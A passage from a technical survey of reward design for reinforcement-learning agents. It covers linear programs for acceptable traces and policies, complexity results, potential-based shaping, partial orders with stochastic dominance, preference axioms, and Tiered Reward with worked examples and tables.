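The trace program ignores transition probabilities, so a positive ε does not guarantee acceptable behaviour when outcomes are random. The hospital cart example shows how this can go wrong. Here the rewards also depend on the next state, so a spill can earn less than an intact fast trip. If the designer asks only for separation, the program's unique optimum assigns 1 to going around, driving slowly and an intact fast trip, and −1 to going through the waiting room and a spill. The policy "around, then slow" earns 2, while "around, then fast" earns 1.8 on average, so the cart drives slowly and the reward is an only-good solution.

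If the designer also ranks intact fast trips above slow ones, the program has to lower the reward for driving slowly to 0 to satisfy the extra comparison. The largest margin is now 1. The fast policy still earns 1.8 on average, but the slow one earns only 1, so the optimal policy is to drive fast, which spills one load in ten, as under reward B.

The plain separating reward worked because both acceptable traces earned the same return. In general, if all acceptable traces earn the same return g and every other trace earns less, a policy has an expected return of g only if it never produces an unacceptable trace. So if any such policy exists, the optimal policies are exactly the ones that never produce an unacceptable trace. A designer can add constraints to the program that make the returns of all acceptable traces equal. These constraints are restrictive, and if the program has no solution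 with them, there may still be other rewards whose optimal policies produce only acceptable traces.

### Lists of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues' algorithm for a set of acceptable policies (SOAP) accounts for chance by replacing the visit counts of a single trace with a policy's expected visit counts, which depend on the transition probabilities.

Computing the reward is difficult because there are so many policies to exclude. A process with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, a little over a million. Abel and colleagues constrain only what they call the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in exactly one state. If only one policy is acceptable, the fringe contains 30 policies.

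The algorithm has four steps:

1. List the fringe.
2. Compute the expected visit counts of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and require that value to exceed the value of each fringe policy by ε. For the looser "range" sense, drop the ties and require every acceptable policy to beat every fringe policy by ε.
4. Maximise ε, with limits on the rewards as before. If the result is positive, return the reward, and otherwise report that none exists.

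The fringe is enough because, by the policy improvement theorem, a series of one-state improvements turns any deterministic policy into one that is optimal in every state.

Suppose that a reward satisfies the fringe constraints, and start a chain from an acceptable policy. The first policy outside the set would be on the fringe, so it would be worth less than the acceptable policy just before it. But no step in the chain lowers the value, so the chain never leaves the set, and some acceptable policy is optimal in every state. Any other policy that is optimal in every state must be acceptable too. One can get to it by swapping one optimal action for another, state by state, and a swap that left the set would produce a fringe policy with the highest value, which the constraints forbid. (The published proof passes over such ties.)

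A chain that starts from any unacceptable policy ends inside the set, so at some point it enters the set from a fringe policy. That fringe policy is worth at least as much as the starting policy and less than every acceptable policy. The starting policy is therefore worth less than every acceptable policy, even if the program has no constraint on it. The algorithm also doesn't miss any solution, because every valid reward has to satisfy the fringe constraints.

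If the state includes the time step and every policy on the list produces only acceptable traces, any reward this algorithm returns is an only-good solution. An optimal agent takes only optimal actions in the states it reaches and never visits the same state twice in a run, so its trace could also have come from an optimal deterministic policy, which is on the list. If the state left out the time step, an agent that randomises could take different actions on two visits to the same state and produce a trace that no listed policy can.

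The list of acceptable policies can be awkward to write. If two policies differ only in states they never reach, the designer has to accept both or neither, and a process with a clock has many such states. Deleting the duplicates from the fringe is unsafe. Suppose an acceptable policy turns left at the start and would sit still if it were ever in the room on the right, where a large reward is available. "Turn right and sit still" is one change away, so the program keeps its value low. "Turn right and take the reward" is two changes away, and no constraint keeps its value low once the duplicate "turn left, but take the reward if ever in the room" is deleted from the fringe.

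### How the work grows

Abel and colleagues prove that all their reward-design problems are solvable in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. This guarantee has a serious limitation, because the input includes the designer's list, which can be very long. With 4 actions and 20 steps there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of actions. To express even a short rule such as "never take the same action three times running", the designer would have to give a verdict on every sequence before running the program. Lists of policies have the same problem, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The paper bounds the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies. This leaves out a factor for the number of states, but the corrected bound is still polynomial.

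The theorem also assumes that a reward may be any real number. Abel and colleagues show that if every reward has to be 0 or 1, designing rewards for a partial order over policies is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known one. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in which one chooses which variables are true so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause contains three variables or three negated variables, and at least one of the three has to hold.

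The agent in their construction makes one choice, which sends it at random to one of several final states. Two reference actions lead for certain to a state worth 0 and a state worth 1. Each variable has a pair of states, one for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to either with equal chance. The designer ranks this action strictly between the two reference actions, so one state in the pair must be worth 1 and the other 0. Each clause has an action that leads to its three states with equal chance, and the designer ranks it above the action worth 0, so at least one of the three must be worth 1. A suitable reward is then a solution to the puzzle. (For clauses of negated variables the paper prints a different inequality, which would require one of the three to fail instead of one to hold.)

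Real-valued rewards avoid this difficulty, because giving 0.5 to every state in the pairs satisfies all these comparisons. Restricting rewards to a few values may therefore make them much harder to compute. The theorem covers orders over policies, with rewards that depend on the next state, but Abel and colleagues don't prove the same for orders over traces.

### One reward for several environments

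A designer may not know exactly which environment the agent will face. If there are a few candidates with the same states and actions, Abel and colleagues put the constraints for all of them into one linear program, which finds a shared reward if one exists. A shared reward may not exist, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

The proof uses two environments in which the agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal chance after a dummy first step. In the first environment, a₁ keeps the agent in its current state and a₂ switches it to the other state. In the second, these effects are reversed. The designer wants the agent to take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. This policy brings the agent to s₁ and keeps it there in the first environment, and does the same with s₂ in the second. A reward on states alone would have to be higher for s₁ than for s₂ in the first environment and lower in the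 second.

This example depends on the restriction to state rewards, since a reward of 1 for a₁ in s₁ and for a₂ in s₂ works in both environments. Abel and colleagues only suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards. The forgotten coin from the previous section proves that they do, at least for acceptable traces. Suppose the coin always lands heads in one environment and always tails in the other. In each, a reward for the right answer is an only-good solution. But the agent answers in the same state m at the same time step in both, so a shared Markov reward would have to be both higher and lower for "heads" than for "tails", which is impossible.

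### Changing an existing reward at least cost

Designers often already have a reward and want to change it as little as possible. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who specifies which actions are admissible in each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only admissible actions in the states it visits, so its choices in states it never visits don't matter. Many judgements about traces fit this form. For example, the cart's designer could forbid "through" at the dock and "fast" in the lobby. The exclusive-or rule does not fit, because whether an action is acceptable in s₁ depends on the action taken in s₀.

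Let R̄ be the original reward and R the new one. The score ρ(π, R) of a policy is its expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ, over a run that never ends. The agent may pick any deterministic policy whose score under R is less than ε below the maximum. The designer chooses R to minimise

‖R̄ − R‖₂ − λ ρ(π, R̄),

where π is the worst policy for the designer among those the agent might pick, and all of those must be admissible. The first term is the cost of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual rewards. The second term credits good performance on the original task, and the designer sets its importance with λ ≥ 0. The constraint is the only-good demand with a margin.

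Suppose there is one state, in which a forbidden action earns 10, an admissible one earns 4, and ε is 2. The designer could cut the forbidden reward from 10 to 2, a change of 8. Lowering the forbidden reward to 6 and raising the admissible one to 8 requires a smaller total change of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this pattern is optimal for their slightly stricter version of the problem, described below, whenever actions don't affect the next state. In each state, the designer raises the reward for the best admissible action, lowers the rewards for other actions that exceed a certain threshold, and leaves the rest unchanged.

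When actions do affect later states, the problem is NP-hard even with λ = 0, and so is approximating it. For any fixed p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose minimum objective value is at most ξ from those whose minimum is more than ξ(|S||A|)^((1−p)/2), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows almost as the square root of the number of state-action pairs.

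This doesn't contradict the polynomial-time result of Abel and colleagues, because their designer lists every acceptable policy, whereas a short table of admissible actions can represent exponentially many. The hard part is finding the admissible policy that can be made optimal with the smallest change to the reward. Once the designer has chosen a policy, the remaining problem is manageable, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* describes earlier work that solved it with a linear program.

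Banihashem and colleagues therefore work with the stricter version, in which the designer picks one admissible policy π and a reward under which every near-optimal policy agrees with π in every state π visits. An optimal solution to this version always satisfies the original constraint, and its objective is worse by at most (ε/μ_min)√(|S||A|), where μ_min is the smallest positive frequency with which any deterministic policy visits any state. In a large process, some policy will visit some state very rarely, which makes μ_min small and the bound loose.

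The stricter version is just as hard to solve exactly, so they use a local search called Constrain&Optimize:

1. Start from the admissible policy that scores best under the original reward, and estimate the cost of making it optimal.
2. Go through the states it visits, beginning where its action looks most expensive to induce. Forbid that action, find the best policy that remains, and estimate its cost.
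3. If the new policy improves the objective, adopt it, keep the extra prohibition and repeat step 2. Stop when no state offers an improvement.

The search always ends because each policy it adopts removes an action from consideration. Its result is at least as good as step 1's under the same cost estimates, but it may miss the best solution.

They tested it on three small navigation problems. In the first, the agent must keep away from a cliff edge. In the second, it must not take an action that an attacker could hijack. In the third, it must stay off the grass, although the original reward function rewards walking there. The table gives the objective for three methods, where lower is better. The middle method picks the policy that gives up the least original reward in any single state.

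| Problem | Best-scoring admissible policy | Smallest sacrifice per state | Constrain&Optimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hijacked action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

The local search did best or tied for best each time, though on an objective that the other two methods address only in part. The policies are more informative than the scores. In the cliff problem, the middle method's agent moves back and forth between the start and the cell below it, which is admissible but useless. In the hijacking problem, the local search steers the agent to a goal worth 5 instead of an admissible goal worth 10, because this takes a smaller change to the reward. A designer would then have to decide whether the smaller change justifies the less valuable goal. The local search also needs a table of all states, so it does not scale to large problems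 in its current form.

### Adding guidance without changing the verdicts

A reward can have the right optimal policies and still be hard to learn from, for instance if the agent receives it only at the end of a long run. Designers then add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, but these can make a correct reward incorrect. Klassen (2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*) recalls an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It received a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

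Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. An agent that gains potential on the way out pays it back on the way home. The form is also necessary if the designer knows nothing about the transitions or the original reward, apart from rescaling, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem. For a known process, other changes can be harmless too. A bigger penalty for an action that was already suboptimal is one.

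With a fixed horizon the theorem needs an extra condition. Over two steps the added rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and, after discounting, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The potential of the middle state cancels. Over H steps every potential cancels except the two at the ends:

shaped return = G(τ) + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

All runs begin in s₀, so the last term shifts every return equally. The final state depends on the agent's actions, so the term γᴴΦ(s_H) can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. After shaping, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the first state, which has the lower reward, whenever γ exceeds 10/99, about 0.1.

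The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends, or to any constant if the horizon is fixed. Shaping then shifts every return by the same amount, so the comparison between any two traces doesn't change, and only-good, separating and order-preserving solutions keep those properties. Grześ points out that a state that can occur both midway and at the end needs its usual potential midway and zero potential at the end. In that case the shaped reward depends on the time step, even if the original was stationary.

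When the original reward is given only for reaching a goal, zero final potential makes learning harder because all runs that miss the goal get the same total reward, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero final potentials, even though this may change the optimal policies. Rewards written by language models also usually lack a guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) claims no such guarantee for its generated rewards, because they aren't potential-based, and warns that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which traces the agent prefers.

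Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, the highest expected return obtainable from each state. With a fixed horizon, this potential depends on the time step and automatically meets the condition at the end, because no reward remains to be earned. The shaped reward then averages 0 for every optimal action. For any other action, its average is negative and equal in size to the expected return lost by taking that action. This is a graded version of the penalty reward from the previous section that doesn't require the designer to know a good policy in advance. But computing the potential requires solving the whole decision problem, so in practice designers use estimates, such as the distance left to the goal.

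## Partial orders over traces and the comparisons a reward adds

When the designer gives only a partial order over traces, the linear program for trace orders has no constraint for the pairs left uncompared. But the reward it returns gives both traces in such a pair a number, so it either ranks one above the other or makes them equal. When outcomes are random, the particular numbers in the reward can change what the agent does.

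### Uncompared is not the same as equal

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, give two reasons why a person's ranking may have gaps. People often have to state preferences with little information and time, and some options have no common basis for comparison, such as sparing one person harm and saving several lives.

Gaps also arise when a designer works for several people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) give each human value, such as benevolence or achievement, its own ranking of traces. Each group of people has its own weights on those values, so two groups can rank the same traces in opposite ways. A designer who doesn't want to take sides can keep just the comparisons that all the groups agree on, which usually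 form a partial order.

Bowling and colleagues warn against treating an uncompared pair as a tie. A tie is a judgement that two options are equally good, as when someone would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana. Someone who cannot weigh justice against mercy has not made that judgement.

A small improvement can distinguish trips that are equally good from trips the designer can't compare. Suppose one hospital cart makes a quiet trip and arrives late, while another makes a noisy trip and arrives on time. If the two trips are equally good, a quiet trip that arrives ten seconds sooner must be better than the noisy one. If the designer can't compare them, ten seconds may not change that. No return can represent this second case, because the noisy trip's return would have to equal the returns of both quiet trips, but the earlier quiet trip must have a higher return than the later one.

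### A choice that the order leaves open

These extra comparisons matter more in a stochastic environment than in a deterministic one, where they may do little harm because any separating reward still leads to an acceptable trace if one is possible.

Suppose traces g₁ and g₂ are acceptable and b is not. The designer ranks both acceptable traces above b but doesn't compare g₁ and g₂ with each other. The agent can choose between a safe policy, which always produces g₂, and a risky policy, which produces g₁ or b with probability ½ each. The table gives two ways to assign utilities (returns for whole traces) and the expected utility of each policy under each assignment.

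| g₁ | g₂ | b | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The utilities in both rows preserve every comparison the designer made and separate the acceptable traces from the unacceptable one. But an agent that maximises the utilities in the top row chooses the risky policy and produces b half the time, although it could have avoided b. As with reward B for the hospital cart, preserving an order over traces doesn't determine what the agent should do when outcomes depend on chance.

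The missing comparison between g₁ and g₂ is only part of the cause. If the designer adds that g₁ is better than g₂, both rows still respect the order. The choice depends on whether the utility of g₂ is above or below the midpoint between the other two, which a ranking doesn't specify. A designer who cares only about acceptability can avoid the problem by giving all acceptable traces the same return, as in the previous section. This adds a comparison the designer never made, but a harmless one here, because either trace is acceptable.

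*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives an example in which the designer can rank the rewards for single steps but has no numbers for them. In state 1, action a keeps the agent where it is, and action b sends it to state 2 half the time. From state 2, the agent returns to state 1 on the next step. The designer ranks the reward for b highest, the reward for a next and the reward for the step back from state 2 lowest. The process never ends, and the discount factor is 0.5. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, always choosing b is better than always choosing a, with a value of 3.2 against 2. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, which fit the same ranking, always choosing a is better, with a value of 18 against 16.

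Weng also proves that if the reward takes only two values and one of them is 0, changing the size of the other value, but not its sign, leaves the optimal policies the same. Similarly, if every acceptable trace has a utility of 1 and every other trace has a utility of 0, maximising expected utility means minimising the violation probability. Any other pair of numbers in the same order would lead to the same policies.

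### Axioms for preferences under chance

A designer needs preferences over probability distributions of traces to choose between options whose outcomes depend on chance. Bowling and colleagues' five axioms specify when a Markov reward can express such preferences. Below, A, B and C are distributions over finite traces, and A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C draws a trace from A with probability p and from C otherwise.

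1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then for some p the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience t before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

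Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy axioms 1 to 4 exactly when each trace can be assigned a utility so that the designer always prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Continuity supplies the number missing from the three-trace example. Suppose g₁ is best, with a utility of 1, and b is worst, with a utility of 0. The utility of g₂ is then the probability p at which a gamble that gives g₁ with probability p and b otherwise is exactly as good as g₂. The designer in the top row of the table would give up g₂ for any gamble with more than a 10% chance of g₁, even though the other outcome is b. A designer who prefers g₁ to g₂ but would accept no extra chance of b to get g₁ violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that dropping this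 axiom leads to rewards that are vectors compared one coordinate at a time.

The fifth axiom is what makes the reward Markov. In terms of utilities, it requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where t·A means that experience t comes first and A follows. Bowling and colleagues state it without utilities, as an indifference between two gambles. When γ(t) = 1, the gambles are easy to describe. A fair coin decides between two futures, and the designer has to put t in front of one of them. The axiom requires the designer not to care which one.

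The reward follows in one step. Let B be the empty trace, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t by itself. For any trace h, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Applying this repeatedly turns the utility of a trace into a discounted sum of rewards, one per transition. The discount may differ between transitions, so a designer who needs a fixed discount must meet a stricter condition.

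The exclusive-or task violates this axiom because the first action reverses the designer's preference between the two second actions. Under the axiom, a shared first experience can only preserve a preference between two futures, weaken it, or, if the discount is 0, eliminate it.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already proved a version without discounting in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). They add a condition called additivity to the four classical axioms. Suppose a gamble leads with probability p to a past h followed by a future, and otherwise to something else. Replacing h with another past must not change how the designer ranks such gambles. Preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when some reward on transitions represents them as a plain sum. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the four classical axioms, additivity is equivalent to their fifth axiom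 with γ(t) = 1.

A partial order over traces violates completeness. A full ranking of traces also violates it on its own, because it doesn't compare the safe and risky policies. Completeness is also demanding because it applies to every distribution over traces, including those that no policy could produce in the environment.

Independence is also open to doubt. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) questions whether preferences over traces should satisfy it, because people often judge a trace partly by what else could have happened. In the example of the clerk with one hospital bed, independence implies that drawing lots is no better than giving the bed directly to either of two equally needy patients. This conflicts with the designer's verdict unless the trace records how the clerk chose.

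### Comparing policies without filling the gaps

A designer who doesn't want to add comparisons to a partial order over traces can compare policies only where that order is enough. A set of traces is increasing if it contains every trace that ranks above at least one of its members. One policy dominates another in the strong stochastic order if, for every increasing set, it is at least as likely to produce a trace in that set, and for at least one increasing set it is more likely.

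In the three-trace example, {g₁} and {g₂} are both increasing sets. The risky policy is more likely to produce g₁, and the safe policy is more likely to produce g₂, so neither dominates the other.

For a finite set of traces, if one policy dominates another, it has a higher expected utility under every utility that respects all the designer's strict comparisons. A policy that is optimal for at least one such utility is therefore undominated. This result helps in finding undominated policies, but an undominated policy can still produce unacceptable traces. The risky policy is optimal for the utilities 1, 0.1 and 0, so it is undominated, even though it produces an avoidable unacceptable trace half the time.

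Rahmani and colleagues also use two orders that compare probabilities over fewer sets of outcomes. For each outcome, the weak order compares the probability of getting that outcome or a better one, while the weak* order compares the probability of getting neither that outcome nor a worse one. All three orders agree if the designer's ranking covers every pair of outcomes, but otherwise they can differ sharply.

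Their running example is a robot bee that pollinates flowers in a garden. The owner distinguishes four outcomes:

- p₁: tulips first, then at least one other kind
- p₂: two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids
- p₃: only tulips
- p₄: only daisies, only orchids or nothing

The best outcome is p₁ and the worst is p₄. The owner doesn't compare p₂ with p₃. Rahmani and colleagues compare distributions over four abstract outcomes that are ordered in the same way. The table shows two of these distributions with the garden's labels. A cautious policy produces p₂ with probability 0.5, p₃ with probability 0.3 and p₄ with probability 0.2. An ambitious policy produces p₁ with probability 0.3, p₂ with probability 0.2 and p₄ with probability 0.5.

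| Set of outcomes | Cautious | Ambitious | Orders that check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0 | 0.3 | strong, weak |
| p₁ or p₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three |
| p₁ or p₃ | 0.3 | 0.3 | all three |
| p₁, p₂ or p₃ | 0.8 | 0.5 | strong, weak* |

The ambitious policy dominates in the weak order, the cautious policy dominates in the weak* order, and neither dominates in the strong order. If p₄ is the one unacceptable outcome, the weak order ranks the ambitious policy, with a violation probability of 0.5, above the cautious policy, with 0.2, because it doesn't compare them on the last row. A designer who cares about acceptability should therefore choose an order that compares policies on the full set of acceptable traces. The strong order always does this, provided no unacceptable trace ranks above an acceptable one.

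### Planning with partially ordered goals

Garden owners don't rank traces one by one, so Rahmani and colleagues start from a short list of goals and build the policy in five steps.

1. The designer writes each goal as a formula in a temporal logic for finite traces, which has operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The formula for p₃ requires the bee to pollinate no daisies or orchids until it pollinates tulips, and none from then on.
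2. The ranking of goals becomes a ranking of traces. A trace may satisfy several formulas, so the method keeps only those that no other satisfied formula beats. One trace is at least as good as another if each formula kept for the one is at least as good as some formula kept for the other.
3. A finite automaton tracks progress towards all the goals during the run. Adding its state to the environment's state makes the outcome readable from the final state.
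4. The designer chooses a stochastic order, which determines the sets of outcomes to check.
5. The planner treats the probability of ending in each set as a separate objective. It looks for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one for which no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

They prove that a Pareto-optimal policy from step 5 is undominated in the chosen stochastic order. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) proves both this and the converse, but only for the weak order.

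Step 2 needs care when a trace can satisfy several goals. If "visit A" is better than "visit B", a trace that visits both places ranks equally with one that visits only A, which is reasonable. But if the designer leaves the two goals uncompared, a trace that visits only A ranks strictly above one that visits both. The formula for B then also counts in ranking the trace that visits both, and it isn't at least as good as the formula for A. This problem doesn't arise in the garden example because no trace can have more than one of its four outcomes.

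In the garden experiment, the bee has enough battery for 12 steps. It has to hide when a wandering bird enters its cell, and it can't pollinate in the rain. Adding the automaton increases the process from 10,460 states to 36,649. Building both versions took about five seconds.

Listing every Pareto-optimal policy is usually infeasible, so Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each stochastic order. For each set, they computed the policy that maximises the weighted sum of the objectives. None of the resulting policies dominated another, as the theorem implies.

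Choosing weights reintroduces the comparisons that the owner declined to make. In the weak order, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the sets {p₁}, {p₁, p₂} and {p₁, p₃}, the planner maximises the expected score at the end of the run. The score is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ for p₁, w₂ for p₂, w₃ for p₃ and 0 for p₄. It is an ordinary numerical reward on the enlarged state, and it ranks p₂ against p₃ by the sizes of w₂ and w₃. The method's advantage is that it lets the designer see a range of undominated policies before choosing one.

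The choice has real consequences. These are four of the ten policies that they list for the weak order when the bee always moves in the direction it chooses:

| Score for p₁, p₂, p₃ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.541, 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 1, 0.438, 0.199 | 0.146 | 0.580 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| 1, 0.208, 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.547 | 0.021 |
| 1, 0.223, 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |

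The probability of the worst outcome varies by a factor of more than three. In the third row, p₃ is worth almost nothing but happens more than half the time, because the bee starts with tulips to keep p₁ possible and often gets no further. No policy reaches p₁ with a probability of 0.25 or more, whatever the weights, because p₁ takes all 12 steps and leaves no time for birds or rain.

The choice of stochastic order has a similar effect. With equal weights, p₁ scores 1 and p₄ scores 0 in all three orders, but p₂ and p₃ each score 1/3 in the weak order, 1/2 in the strong order and 2/3 in the weak* order. When the bee moves reliably, the reported policies have the same outcome probabilities under all three orders: 0.241 for p₁, 0.053 for p₂, 0.699 for p₃ and 0.007 for p₄. Rahmani and colleagues then made the movements unreliable, so that the bee reaches its intended cell with probability 0.7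 and otherwise drifts sideways.

| Order | Score for p₂ and p₃ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 1/3 | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| strong | 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| weak* | 2/3 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The bee now has little chance of the best outcome, so it mostly settles for p₂ instead of starting with tulips. As the middle score rises, the bee gives up its remaining chance of p₁ to make p₄ slightly less likely.

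### Tiered Reward

Temporal logic and automata are more complex than necessary for a task that consists of reaching good states and avoiding bad ones. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for setting rewards in such tasks without knowing the transition probabilities. It divides the states into goals, obstacles and background states. A run effectively ends when it reaches a goal or an obstacle, and the agent collects that state's reward once.

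Zhou and colleagues' ranking can compare any two single runs. Reaching a goal is best, and sooner is better. Reaching an obstacle is worst, and later is better. Some pairs of policies, however, remain unranked. Zhou and colleagues leave open, for instance, whether a 5% higher chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle. They say one policy dominates another if, at every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal by then and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle, with at least one of these probabilities differing at some time step. This is stochastic dominance for their ranking of runs.

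One proposal is to be indifferent between two policies when neither dominates the other. This works as a decision to accept any undominated policy, but not as a judgement that the two are equally good. A slightly improved version of one policy might still be incomparable with the other. If incomparable policies were equally good, the improved version would be both better than the original and equal to it.

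A natural reward for this task gives obstacles the least, background states more and goals the most. This isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 such rewards at random for the textbook grid world with a goal and a fire (they call it lava), and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. Their condition for a Tiered Reward is

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the return for wandering among background states forever. Call it c. A run that reaches a goal at step t has a return of

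c + γᵗ(r_goal − c),

and a run that hits an obstacle at step t has a return of

c − γᵗ(c − r_obstacle).

Under the condition, both differences in brackets are positive. Reaching a goal is therefore worth more than c, and worth more the sooner it happens. Hitting an obstacle is worth less than c, but the loss is smaller the later it happens. The returns respect the whole ranking of runs, so every optimal policy is undominated, by the earlier connection between utilities and dominance. Zhou and colleagues prove this directly by writing out the difference between the expected returns of two policies.

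Three rewards for the grid world, where γ is 0.9, illustrate the condition:

| Lava | Background | Goal | Wandering forever (c) | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | undominated |
| −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | undominated |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | dominated |

The last reward fails because hitting the lava brings a single penalty of 1, while wandering brings a total penalty of up to 9. The middle reward narrowly misses the condition because c equals the reward for lava, but its policy is still undominated, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

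The argument also works with a fixed horizon, provided that the background reward lies between the other two, but it depends on discounting. Without a discount, each background step adds the same amount whether the run ends at a goal or an obstacle. A negative amount favours reaching either one early, and a positive amount favours reaching either one late.

An undominated policy may still hit obstacles that the agent could have avoided. Suppose a long route always reaches the goal at step 10, and a shortcut ends at step 2, half the time at the goal and half the time at an obstacle. Neither policy dominates, because the shortcut is more likely to have reached the goal by step 2. Let γ be 0.9, with rewards of 1 for the goal, 0 for background states and −0.01 for the obstacle. The long route is then worth about 0.35 and the shortcut about 0.40, so the optimal policy hits the obstacle half the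 time. If the obstacle's reward is −1 instead, the shortcut is worth 0 and the agent takes the long route. Both reward functions are Tiered Rewards, so a designer who regards obstacles as unacceptable still has to choose the size of the penalty.

### More tiers and faster learning

The rule extends to more than three levels, for example when a task has subgoals. With k tiers, from worst to best, the rewards have to satisfy

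r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)^(k−1) ≤ 0.

One step in a tier therefore carries a larger penalty than staying forever in the tier above. Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as a ratchet, in which the agent moves up as fast as it can and avoids falling back.

The formal guarantee for k tiers is weaker than that description suggests. According to the theorem, no other policy can keep the agent out of the worst tier at least as well while reaching every other tier at least as early. The theorem is about first visits, but its proof counts all visits. The proof also relies only on the worst tier having the lowest reward, so it doesn't justify the steep spacing between the other tiers.

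Zhou and colleagues' experiments compare how fast agents learn with Tiered Reward and with two alternatives, but don't measure how often the agents hit obstacles. One alternative is an action penalty, which gives −1 per step and +1 at the goal. The other adds potential-based shaping to that penalty, using the tier rewards as potentials so that it has the same information about tiers as Tiered Reward. In a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned fastest with Tiered Reward.

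Shaping at first did far worse than even the plain action penalty, partly because of the set-up. The potentials are negative, so with discounting the shaping term is positive whenever the agent stays within a tier. The algorithm's initial estimates of 0 for every action therefore no longer made untried actions look attractive. When Zhou and colleagues started all the estimates at a very high value, shaping improved, but Tiered Reward still did better.

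Further experiments used neural networks that learned three small navigation tasks from images, with 30 runs for each reward. Tiered Reward again did best by the end of training, as measured by each task's original reward. In a task with four connected rooms, networks trained with it learned more slowly at first than those trained with shaping, and the results varied widely between runs. The comparison with the action penalty is less informative, because in two of the tasks the tiers encode the distance to the goal and the penalty does not.

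Adding tiers sped up learning in most of the small grids, but the rewards quickly become extreme as tiers are added. One five-tier example with γ = 0.99 has rewards of 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505. Neural networks usually need small rewards, and rescaling these to between −1 and 0 leaves the top two tiers only about a millionth apart. Zhou and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.5 in their tests of more tiers to limit this effect. Learning in the four-room task still got steadily worse beyond five tiers, which they attribute to higher tiers becoming numerically indistinguishable.

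## Rewards that depend on the whole trace

Suppose the agent receives nothing until the run ends, then 0 if the complete trace is acceptable and −1 if it isn't. This reward is not Markov, but it settles the existence question for every finite process with a fixed horizon:

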